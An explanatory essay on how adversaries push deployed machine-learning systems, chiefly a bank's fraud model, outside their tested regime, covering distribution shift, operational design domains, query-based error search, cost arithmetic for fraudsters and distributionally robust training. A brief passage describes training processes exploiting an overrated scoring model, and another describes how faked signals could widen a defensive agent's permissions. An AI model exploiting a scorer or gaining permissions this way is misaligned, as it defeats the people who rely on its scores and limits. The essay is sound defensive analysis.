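# Adversaries who deliberately push deployed AI systems out of distribution

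## What familiar regimes, novelty and attack mean

A machine-learning system learns its task from examples, and most of the evidence that it works comes from tests on more examples of the same kind. Companies and regulators therefore tend to trust it only within a familiar regime, meaning conditions like those in its training and tests. A self-driving car may operate in one city in dry weather, and a bank may let a model approve small online payments but not business loans. A system can leave its regime through natural novelty, which is unfamiliar input that arises without anyone trying to make the system fail, such as a new road layout or a new way of paying. An adversary is anyone who influences what the system receives and gains from its mistakes, such as an attacker, fraudster or competitor. Because an adversary can look for conditions in which the system does badly, some people argue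 that restricting it to a familiar regime protects nobody. Researchers also disagree about whether novelty and attack are one problem or two. Both disputes use terms from statistics, safety engineering and computer security, and a model that screens payments for fraud can illustrate nearly all of them.

### The training distribution and average accuracy

Suppose a bank wants to block fraudulent online payments. It collects a year of past payments, with the amount, the recipient, the hour, the age of the account and the customer's recent purchases, and labels each one fraudulent or legitimate. A model trained on these records gives each new payment a risk score, and the bank blocks payments that score above some threshold. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study on payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes the usual arrangement as such a model working alongside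 hand-written rules. The labels arrive late, because a fraud typically comes to light only when the customer disputes the charge. When the bank blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment would have turned out to be fraud.

The bank's records contain many grocery orders and very few purchases of jewellery at four in the morning. A distribution is this pattern of how often different inputs occur, and the training distribution is the one behind the training records. To test the model, the bank holds back some records and checks the model's answers on them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that held-back data are almost always drawn at random from the same set of samples as the training data. The score therefore depends on the distribution as well as the model. A score of 99% means that the model gets 99 in 100 payments right when payments arrive in the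 same proportions as in those records.

Fraud is also so rare that a plain average can mislead. About 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) from the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). A model that approved every payment would be right about 99.985% of the time but would stop no fraud. Analysts also measure recall (the share of frauds that the model catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are real frauds). Both are still averages over the payments in the test. Tan and colleagues tested their systems on 16,140 payments, of which 5.04% were fraudulent because the researchers kept every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments. The same systems would have lower precision on the full stream, where more legitimate payments could raise false alarms.

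A model's overall error rate depends on the mix of cases it receives. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of fraud in business cheque deposits, includes a stress test in which the share of clients with accounts younger than 18 months rises from its natural 5.6% to 20.7%. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a model misjudges 1% of payments from older accounts and 10% from young ones. If payments divide in the same way as clients, its overall error is about 1.5% with the natural mix and 2.9% with the shifted one, although the model is the same. The error rate is 10% for a fraudster who uses only young accounts, and the average is irrelevant to one who has found a particular payment that the model always approves.

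That is the difference between the average case, performance over inputs as they normally occur, and the worst case, performance on the most damaging inputs available. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, states it formally. Write *h* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *D* for the distribution. The average error is the probability that the model is wrong on a random draw:

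err(*h*; *D*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*]

The robust risk lets an adversary replace *x* with any alternative *z* from a set *U*(*x*), and counts a mistake if even one alternative fools the model:

R(*h*; *D*) = E[ max over *z* in *U*(*x*) of 1{*h*(*z*) ≠ *y*} ]

The expression in braces equals 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise. For a purchase with a stolen card, *U*(*x*) might contain the same purchase at another hour or from another shop; every version is fraud, so *y* stays fixed. The quantity takes the worst case over the alternatives in *U*(*x*), then averages over the starting points. When *U*(*x*) contains only *x*, it reduces to the ordinary error. Robustness, which is how well performance holds when inputs change, means little until *U* specifies the kind of change. Montasser also considers test inputs that are not limited to such a set, in a setting where the system may abstain, meaning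 it declines to decide and usually hands over to a person or a safe default.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) sort shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, more customers may shop at night, but a legitimate night-time order is still legitimate. In a label shift, the frequency of the answers changes. Fraud may become more common, for instance, while fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answer for some of them has changed.

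Fraud data provide real examples. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of Bitcoin transactions, the share of illicit transactions fell from about 14% to under 2% partway through the test period. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell, even though the measured features of the transactions changed only modestly. Part of the drop in F1 is arithmetic, because when there are fewer real frauds, the same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of all alarms. Concept shift is harder for a bank to deal with. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes how fraudsters can preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions while changing the underlying fraud, which a monitor that compares only the inputs would not detect.

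"Out of distribution" describes inputs that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. It applies to a single payment, whereas a shift concerns the whole stream. A rise in young accounts from 5.6% to 20.7% is a shift, even if every account is of a kind seen in training. One bizarre payment in ten million is out of distribution but barely changes the distribution. The term has no sharp boundary. Lohn found that the performance of the models he tested declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, applies the term more loosely, to data from a different time and possibly from different conditions.

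New fraud patterns can arrive faster than a bank can retrain its model. In the eighth of the nine weeks that Tan and colleagues replayed, confirmed frauds jumped to 235, after weekly counts between 38 and 90. A coordinated run of low-value payments accounted for 206 of them. Two versions of a standard model, one of them periodically retrained, missed much of the run because both were last trained before it.

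### Written conditions

Safety engineers usually describe the boundary of a familiar regime in words. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of written conditions, such as place, weather, task and users, under which an autonomous system is approved to operate. The term comes from driving. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the standard definition from the engineering body SAE, which includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain road features. The European aviation regulator extends the idea to any AI-based system, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes. The bank could write an ODD that limits its fraud model to online payments of up to €2,000, from accounts at least three months old, to recipients in the European Economic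 Area (EEA).

A document like this restricts the system through yes-or-no tests, such as whether the recipient is in the EEA. It does not record how often anything happens inside the boundary, which is what a distribution records. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the premise that no one can list every driving situation a domain admits, and proposes adding probabilities to the description. People also describe a driving domain by weather, roads and traffic, while a neural network receives pixels, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the distribution of such sensor data as conceptually distinct from the domain described in words. Part of the difficulty is that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical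 Machine Learning* (2026) notes about vision systems for landing aircraft.

So an input can satisfy every written condition and still be unlike anything in training. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, and the model may never have learned it. They add that the model can also fail on a sign that the data cover adequately, because of how it was trained. Ryan and McDermid show an object detector labelling street art on a building as a bus, and an ordinary list of road types, weather and hours would not exclude a painted wall.

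### Four kinds of input

The bank's written conditions let us separate four cases. The first is ordinary input, such as a customer's weekly grocery order for €80. The order meets the conditions and the training records contain thousands like it, so the model's test results are good evidence of how well it will handle the order.

AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf are a current example of natural novelty, since nobody involved wants the model to fail. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells bot protection. More than 65% of its customers encountered AI agents on logins, registrations or checkouts between July and September 2026, and 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions disclosed no verified identity. These are a vendor's figures from its own customers, so they may not hold for banks in general. An agent's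 purchase can still meet all three of the bank's conditions, because none of them concerns whether a person or an agent makes the purchase, but its timing and browsing look unlike anything from a year in which only people shopped.

An adversarial input is one that someone chose because it makes the system err, and it can lie inside the written conditions. For example, a fraudster persuades an account holder, perhaps by telephone, to send €1,500 to a recipient in the EEA. The customer, device and password are all genuine. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the EBA and ECB data, and EBA (2025) counts it among the newer frauds that have grown as stronger identity checks blocked older ones. Such a payment may even be in distribution, because people also send €1,500 to new recipients for legitimate reasons.

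An adversary can also go outside the written conditions for the model's use, for example by using a stolen card number to buy from a seller outside the EEA. Card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA than for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB link this gap to European rules on customer authentication, which need not apply outside the EEA. A written condition helps only if a check enforces it. If the payment still reaches the model, the model will score it, but no test result will support that score.

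Here, novelty and attack differ in who chose the input and why, which may not be apparent from the input itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that attackers posed as AI agents in 414,210 visits to one marketplace to test stolen passwords, and that a real agent passed as an ordinary desktop browser.

### What an adversary can change, know and do

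Many readers will know adversarial inputs only as photographs with a layer of noise, too faint for a person to see, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. These small-perturbation attacks dominated research for years after 2013. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition, based on whether an adversary supplied the input, whatever it looks like. The paper ranks adversaries by how freely they can choose the input. The most constrained can make only changes that a person could not detect. Those with more freedom can make any change that preserves the content, and those with more still can supply any input that would not look suspicious. Some adversaries need only deliver a certain payload, and some face no constraint at all. A card thief probably belongs in the payload group, since he can alter almost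 anything about a payment except that the money or the goods must reach him.

Attackers often make plainly visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who restream pay-per-view boxing matches and crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright matching. Viewers can see the alteration and do not mind. Vassilev and colleagues describe a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get false driving licences past a face-recognition service.

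Adversaries differ, too, in what they know. In the terms that Vassilev and colleagues use, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. Few real attackers are in that position, but testers assume it in order to study the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside and can only submit inputs and read the answers; recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to find an input that the model gets wrong. Gray-box attackers fall in between, knowing perhaps the features that a model uses but not its parameters. A fraudster can learn from outcomes even without formal access, because every approved or declined payment carries some information about where the threshold lies. (An adversary with a hand in the training data can corrupt the model itself. That is poisoning, a separate problem from the choice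 of inputs to a finished system.)

An adaptive adversary changes the inputs after seeing how the system or its defence responds. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker settles on a method first, the resulting inputs have their own distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. But if the method depends on the defender's current model, every retraining also changes the attack, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. *FraudFox* (2026), a system in production in online retail, handles this arms race separately from changes that no adversary caused, such as a different number of human investigators next month.

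Attackers, fraudsters and competitors also want different things. An attacker in the narrow sense may want to put a system out of service, make it misbehave or extract private information from it. This is generally a crime unless the owner has agreed to it, as owners do when they hire researchers to test their defences. Fraudsters want money and will exploit whichever error pays. Their deception is unlawful however simple the method. A competitor wants to win a sale, a trade or a game, and often breaks no law by exploiting a machine's weakness. For example, a shop may study how a rival's pricing software reacts and set its own prices accordingly, and a Go player may steer towards positions that a program misjudges. Competitors are still bound by the rules of their market or game, and in financial markets some ways of misleading other traders' software count as illegal manipulation.

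## The argument that familiar regimes give no protection against attackers

### The case for restriction

Engineers approved equipment for stated conditions long before anyone built machine learning into it. Ryan and McDermid explain that the practice suits physical components because designers can build a part for a certain temperature range, for example, and a simple sensor check shows when the temperature leaves that range. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) presents its guidance on AI as a more formal version of what aviation already does. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning component. The operational design domain guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in service. In a later paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities,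 EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask each applicant where the boundaries of that domain lie and which uses fall outside it.

Road vehicles now have comparable rules. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a structured, evidence-backed argument, called a safety case, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists the conditions a manufacturer has to describe, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

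In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the idea to general-purpose AI. She argues that such models have so many possible applications that nobody can assess their risks without first defining an operating envelope, which gives test engineers specific questions they can answer. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. "There is no standard assurance or assessment approach for 'generic' vehicle types," she writes. Similarly, evidence that a car drives safely on a highway in clear weather does not justify releasing it onto city streets.

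A narrow domain also allows dense testing. If a model takes four inputs with 20 possible values each, a computer can check all 160,000 combinations, so an attacker has no untested input to find. This advantage disappears quickly as the number of inputs grows, since 20 such inputs have about 10²⁶ combinations. For a domain as open as driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls only for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

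Finally, an organisation can enforce its exclusions, and it can exclude actions as well as inputs. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the operational design domain to AI agents that defend computer networks. In its worked example, an agent may isolate test machines by itself but needs two approvals before acting on customer-facing services, and it may not revoke credentials across a whole organisation. When information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the agent may only propose actions. The aim is to permit autonomy only where actions are "bounded, interruptible, recoverable, and reconstructable from evidence".

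I think limits on what the system can do are the best part of the case, because they work without predicting inputs. If a bank's software prevents the fraud model from approving payments over €2,000, an attacker can't get a larger payment through that model, however well it is disguised. The rest of the case depends on inputs in deployment resembling those in the tests.

### The argument in four premises

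Khlaaf herself separates two aims that restriction can easily blur. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming its surroundings, and security work tries to stop hostile surroundings from harming the system. Certification for stated conditions grew up around safety. The argument against relying on it begins by adding an opponent:

1. The system's safety record is evidence only about inputs like those in its tests.
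2. Someone hostile can influence the inputs that the system receives.
3. That person gains when the system fails, and can search for failures cheaply.
4. The system cannot reliably tell when it has left its familiar regime.

If all four premises hold, the record is no evidence of how often the system will fail once such a person is present. This does not show that restriction protects nobody, since a model with a good record might also do well against attackers, and a cap on payments still limits each loss.

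Writers on military AI have put forward most of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, contrasts learned models with older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace. ARI cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone and satellite images, as a system whose record did not carry over to new conditions. Maven's early training images came from the war in Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until new images of Ukraine were added to the training data. No enemy caused that failure, but ARI expects a capable opponent to cause such failures on purpose by studying a system and pushing it past the boundary of reliable performance. It also holds that neither the operator nor the system can flag the resulting errors in real time. Maven does not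 fit that last claim well, because people did notice that it was failing, although perhaps not as fast as a targeting decision would require.

An attacker gains an advantage only if some untested variations cause errors and the attacker can find them. An earlier policy report, the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, argues that attackers have the advantage because training data are finite, while the variations an attacker can create are infinite. Infinite variation isn't enough, because a thermostat also faces infinitely many temperatures and can handle all of them correctly. The report's historical example does meet both conditions, though it involves no computer. Before D-Day the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German reconnaissance, which looked for the shapes and markings of tanks, took them for an invasion force.

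The broadest claim about how often attackers can find such errors comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit led by Adam Gleave. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) gives FAR.AI's best guess that every machine-learning system then performing a non-trivial task was "exploitable by a moderately resourced adversary". FAR.AI knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and cited failures in image classifiers, language models, robot controllers and a Go program that plays better than any human. It acknowledged that ordinary software has flaws too, but argued that most attackers cannot find a serious one in a major operating system, whereas exploiting a learned model is often easy.

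The statement also divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. This makes it difficult to refute, since a sceptic can always say that a surviving defence has not been attacked hard enough. Most of the evidence consists of research demonstrations, and the authors accept that few people were then losing large sums through AI vulnerabilities. Their forecast was less absolute, with a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

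FAR.AI's main worry was how models are trained, rather than fraud. Developers often train one model to earn high scores from another, and the training process can find and exploit whatever the scoring model overrates, much as an attacker would, even if nobody involved is hostile. The premise about a hostile person could therefore be broader, because any process that selects inputs for their effect on the system can do the same damage.

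### How one rare error can outweigh millions of good decisions

Suppose the bank's model errs on 1 in 100,000 ordinary transactions, or about 1,000 times in 100 million. A fraudster who finds one fraudulent transaction that the model wrongly approves can cause as many errors by repeating it 1,000 times. In general, if the ordinary error rate is *p*, a fraudster who repeats an error *k* times causes about as many errors as *k*/*p* ordinary transactions.

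The effect on the overall error rate is just as large. If those 1,000 repeats arrive among a million ordinary transactions, the ordinary transactions produce about 10 errors and the repeats produce 1,000. Hostile transactions are 0.1% of the total but account for 99% of the errors, and the overall rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

The fraudster must first find the error. The simplest method is to submit ordinary, unaltered examples until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If the model's error rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the first success takes 100,000 tries on average, and the chance of success reaches 10% after about 10,500 tries and 50% after about 69,000.

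Even this probably overstates the difficulty, because a fraudster's chance of success depends on the share of frauds the model misses, which can be high even when its error rate across all payments is very low. If frauds make up 15 in every 100,000 payments, roughly the European card figure, a model could miss one fraud in 15 and still err on only 1 in 100,000 payments overall. A fraudster submitting typical frauds would then need about 15 tries to get one through.

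Feedback from the system shortens the search further, by an amount that depends on what each answer reveals. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) compared ways of choosing which of a model's predictions to check. On one dataset, its guided method found errors at four times the rate implied by the model's own confidence over the first 20 queries, and at more than twice that rate over 50. The other methods found errors at almost exactly the implied rate. A fourfold gain would cut the bank example from 100,000 tries to 25,000. Other searches are far shorter. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defended model of the time on images of handwritten digits with lines drawn across them at random angles, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

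A blind search pays, on average, when *k* × *g* exceeds *c*/*p*, where *k* is the number of times the fraudster can repeat a success, *g* is the gain from each success, *c* is the cost of each failed try, and *p* is the chance that a try succeeds. Suppose a search takes 100,000 tries on average and each success brings in €50. With 1,000 repeats, the search pays as long as a failed try costs less than €0.50. If the bank notices the pattern after ten repeats, the limit falls to half a cent. But for a fraudster who needs only 15 tries, ten repeats would cover failures costing up to about €33 each. Stopping repeats quickly therefore helps much more when errors are hard to find than when they are common.

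Exact repetition is also harder than the arithmetic implies. Many fraud models take a customer's recent purchases into account, so the thousandth copy of a payment is not the same input as the first. Fraudsters can still repeat a pattern, as in the coordinated run of low-value payments at Coinbase. In a separate note in Gilmer's paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that the proportion of inputs that cause errors usually matters less for security than whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

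### Errors outside the regime and errors inside it

The fraudster in this example never has to leave the familiar regime, because the repeated payment can satisfy every written condition and resemble thousands in the training data. An attacker may also push the system outside the regime, where it has no track record, but restricting the system to familiar inputs prevents only that kind of attack. Even a perfectly enforced restriction leaves every error the model makes on inputs inside the regime. High average accuracy shows that ordinary use rarely triggers these errors, but some may still exist.

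Errors inside the regime also make the fourth premise unnecessary. A flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would let them through, because they are familiar.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for errors on inputs like those a model was trained on. They generated about half a million images of objects, drawing the camera and light settings from known ranges, so they could verify that a new image still belonged to the training distribution. They then took images that a model had classified correctly and searched nearby settings. In over 71% of cases they found a camera position that made the model fail, with an average change of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting made it fail in 42% of cases. The models were only 58% to 82% accurate on objects they had seen in training, so the result is weak evidence about a system that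 almost never errs.

A simpler experiment in the same paper comes closer to that situation. The researchers trained classifiers to separate two groups of artificial data points, and the models scored above 99%. Until the training sets became very large, the search found an error near almost every point that a model had classified correctly. In a version where 100 numbers described each point, adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points brought no improvement. More data eventually helped, but points with 100 numbers required almost 100 times as many examples as points with 20. With 500 numbers, ten million examples were not enough. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar result on another artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than 1 in 100 million test points.

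These findings limit the case for dense testing. A domain can sound narrow, such as one city in dry weather, while its images contain millions of varying pixels. Exhaustive testing requires a small number of distinct inputs, and few tasks for which people choose machine learning have that property. Artificial data may exaggerate the problem, since Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had shown the same tight link between test error and vulnerability for real images.

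Keeping attackers from leading a system out of its regime is difficult too. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding system responsible for ensuring that the model receives only inputs that meet the written conditions and match the data used in development. A sensor can check the temperature, but no comparable instrument measures whether a street scene resembles the training images. Ryan and McDermid warn that relying on the written conditions alone creates false confidence. They cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, a sight most human drivers would recognise.

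Attackers can target the enforcement mechanism itself, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge about the logs and guardrails in their own design. Their framework also can temporarily allow an agent to isolate live systems it may not normally touch when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check. This exception is sensible in an emergency, but an intruder who could fake both signals would widen the agent's permissions.

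### Where the argument can fail

Whether the four premises hold depends on the deployment. A record covers more than inputs like those tested if tests or proofs cover every input. FAR.AI accepts this in its statement, giving the example of a tic-tac-toe program that no opponent can exploit, and would not be surprised to see a poker program whose losses to any opponent have a known limit. Physical components are a partial exception, because engineers can often predict how a part will behave between two tested temperatures. The evidence to ask for is therefore a count of the possible inputs, or a reason to expect smooth behaviour between the tested ones. Testers can also add attacks to the record, as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends for the US Air Force. The record then covers similar attacks, so its value depends on how closely later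 attackers resemble the testers.

Strangers cannot influence the inputs to some systems. A model that reads vibration sensors inside a sealed machine may be one example, and an organisation can sometimes achieve the same protection by limiting who may supply inputs. The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, attacks on AI. A fraud model cannot restrict its inputs this way, because its purpose is to judge payments from strangers. CSET's *Hacking AI*, a paper on national security, adds that some attacks on machine learning need little or no access to the victim's network. To find out whether strangers can influence a particular system, its owner would have to trace each input back to the people who can change it, including indirectly, as when someone alters a road sign that a camera will later see.

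The most direct criticism is of the premise that attackers gain from finding failures and can search for them easily. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, studied attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI. They found many of them infeasible because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the system and a workable way to deliver the attack. Older methods that do not target the AI were often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, and that conventional hacking of an AI system is often more practical for someone who already has access.

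Both findings are evidence against elaborate attacks. They are weaker evidence against the premise itself, because an ordinary disguise that also makes the model miss an object is still an adversarial input, and it takes little effort. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats a sign detector every time. They also describe an exception that depends on incentives. Companies often deploy statistical malware detectors that they assume a motivated attacker could fool, but in settings where attackers have little economic reason to try. The useful evidence here is how much an attacker loses by failing, how much they gain by succeeding, and how many times they can repeat the attempt before someone intervenes.

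The last premise would be false for a system that recognised unfamiliar inputs and handed them to a person. A detector's score on randomly chosen unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of this ability, since an attacker will look for the ones it misses. The relevant test is how often the detector misses inputs from people who know it is there and are trying to get past it.

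## The case that novelty and attack are one problem

A fraud detection model learns a rule that separates the legitimate payments in its training records from the fraudulent ones. The rule may depend on something that only happened to accompany legitimate payments, such as a pause of several seconds between opening a shop's page and paying. The model would then flag a shopping agent that pays instantly and approve a fraudster who waits a few seconds first. The bank would call the first failure novelty and the second an attack, but both happen because the model didn't learn the concept the bank intended. On this view, an adversary finds errors that were already in the model and that an honest customer might have run into later.

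Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both problems in terms of the error set *E*, which contains every input that the model gets wrong. Researchers who study novelty measure how often a random input from a changed distribution lands in *E*, while those who study attacks measure how far an ordinary input is from the nearest point of *E*. If *E* were empty, both problems would disappear. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, accordingly use attacks to study how classifiers work. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and an attack reveals where two regions come close together.

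Stated like this, the view is nearly true by definition, because every mistake belongs to *E*. It becomes a substantial claim only if improving one of the two measurements also improves the other. Its supporters offer a general formula, a geometric derivation and some measurements of neural networks.

### A single formula for shifts and attacks

The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a method for making decisions when the exact probabilities are unknown. It picks the decision that does best under the worst distribution consistent with what is known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

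For a machine-learning model, write *θ* for the model's parameters, *z* for an input together with its label, and *ℓ*(*θ*; *z*) for the loss, a number that is larger for worse mistakes. Ordinary training looks for the *θ* with the smallest average loss on the training distribution *P*. Distributionally robust training solves a harder problem:

min over *θ* of { max over *Q* with *W*(*Q*, *P*) ≤ *ρ* of E_Q[*ℓ*(*θ*; *z*)] }

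For a fixed model, the part in braces finds the distribution *Q*, within distance *ρ* of the training distribution, that gives the largest average loss. The outer part then chooses the model that minimizes this largest loss.

*W* is usually a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the contents of one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other. In *ChequeMark*'s stress test, for example, the share of clients with young accounts rises from 5.6% to 20.7%. Suppose that every young account is one year old, every other account is six years old, and only age counts. The change then moves 15.1% of clients by five years, or about 0.76 years per client. If *ρ* is one year, this shift is in the set.

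A natural shift is thus one *Q* in the set, and an attack is the *Q* with the largest loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes the procedure as a game against "some fictitious adversary or 'nature'". *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) lists covariate shift, changes of domain and attacks together as reasons to want such protection. If a model's average loss is at most 3% on the worst *Q*, it is at most 3% on every other *Q* in the set, including shifts that nobody thought of. But a model can do well on ten natural shifts and still do badly on the one distribution an attacker would choose. The formula therefore supports defending against attack and getting protection from novelty as a by-product.

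Adversarial training, the usual defence for image classifiers, fits the same scheme. It trains a model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to fool it. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this is the special case in which *ρ* limits how far each input may move, rather than the average across inputs. The part in braces then becomes Montasser's robust risk, where each input has its own set of permitted alternatives. An average limit gives the adversary more freedom. Bai and colleagues train against a version that averages squared distances, so an adversary who alters only 1 input in 100 can move each altered input ten times as far as an adversary who moves every input equally.

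No computer can search every distribution *Q* directly. Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed limit on movement with a penalty weighted by *γ*, which splits the problem into a separate one for each training example *z*₀. Each requires finding the *z* that maximises *ℓ*(*θ*; *z*) − *γc*(*z*, *z*₀), where *c* measures the size of the change from *z*₀ to *z*. The algorithm draws an example, alters it in small steps that raise this quantity, and trains the model on the altered version. This takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, and the guarantees cover only small to moderate changes and sufficiently smooth losses. More recently, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) applied two new methods of this kind both to attacks on image classifiers and to control tasks with uncertain physical parameters and no attacker.

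How much the formula unifies novelty and attack depends on the distance it uses. A *φ*-divergence compares how probable each outcome is under two distributions, so it suits changes in the proportions of familiar inputs. A Wasserstein set also contains distributions with inputs absent from the training data. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein sets, but no strong theoretical connection for *φ*-divergences.

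### From random noise to the nearest error

The formula expresses both problems together. Ford and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model's failures under random noise predict how close its nearest adversarial input is.

Take an image *x*₀ that a model classifies correctly, and add Gaussian noise, meaning an independent normal random number with standard deviation *σ* for each pixel value. Suppose the model's decision boundary near *x*₀ is flat, so that every error lies beyond a plane at distance *d*. Movement parallel to the plane never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters. That part is itself a normal random number with standard deviation *σ*, however many pixels the image has. Writing Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard normal number is below *t*, the error rate *μ* under noise is

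*μ* = Φ(−*d*/*σ*), and therefore *d* = −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.1, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. If the model errs on 1% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, away. The typical noise is therefore about 167 times as long as the shortest change that causes an error. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.23 alters each value by about 0.0006, less than a fifth of one step on a 256-level brightness scale. Random noise mostly moves the image in directions that bring it no closer to the boundary, while an attacker can choose the most direct route.

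For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error, and vice versa. A 1% error rate in heavy noise is therefore enough to allow imperceptible attacks, even if the network has no peculiar defect.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs. For each test image they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024,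 so a prediction based on one kind of mistake can overstate the safe distance tenfold.

A theorem about Gaussian distributions removes the need to assume a flat boundary. Whatever the shape of *E*, if noise produces errors at a rate *μ* below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. However, the theorem measures distance from the noisy copies, and an attacker usually starts from a clean image, so a curved error region could in principle lie far from the clean image and still cover much of the noise around it. Ford and colleagues did find an exception, a network for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but did no better in noise.

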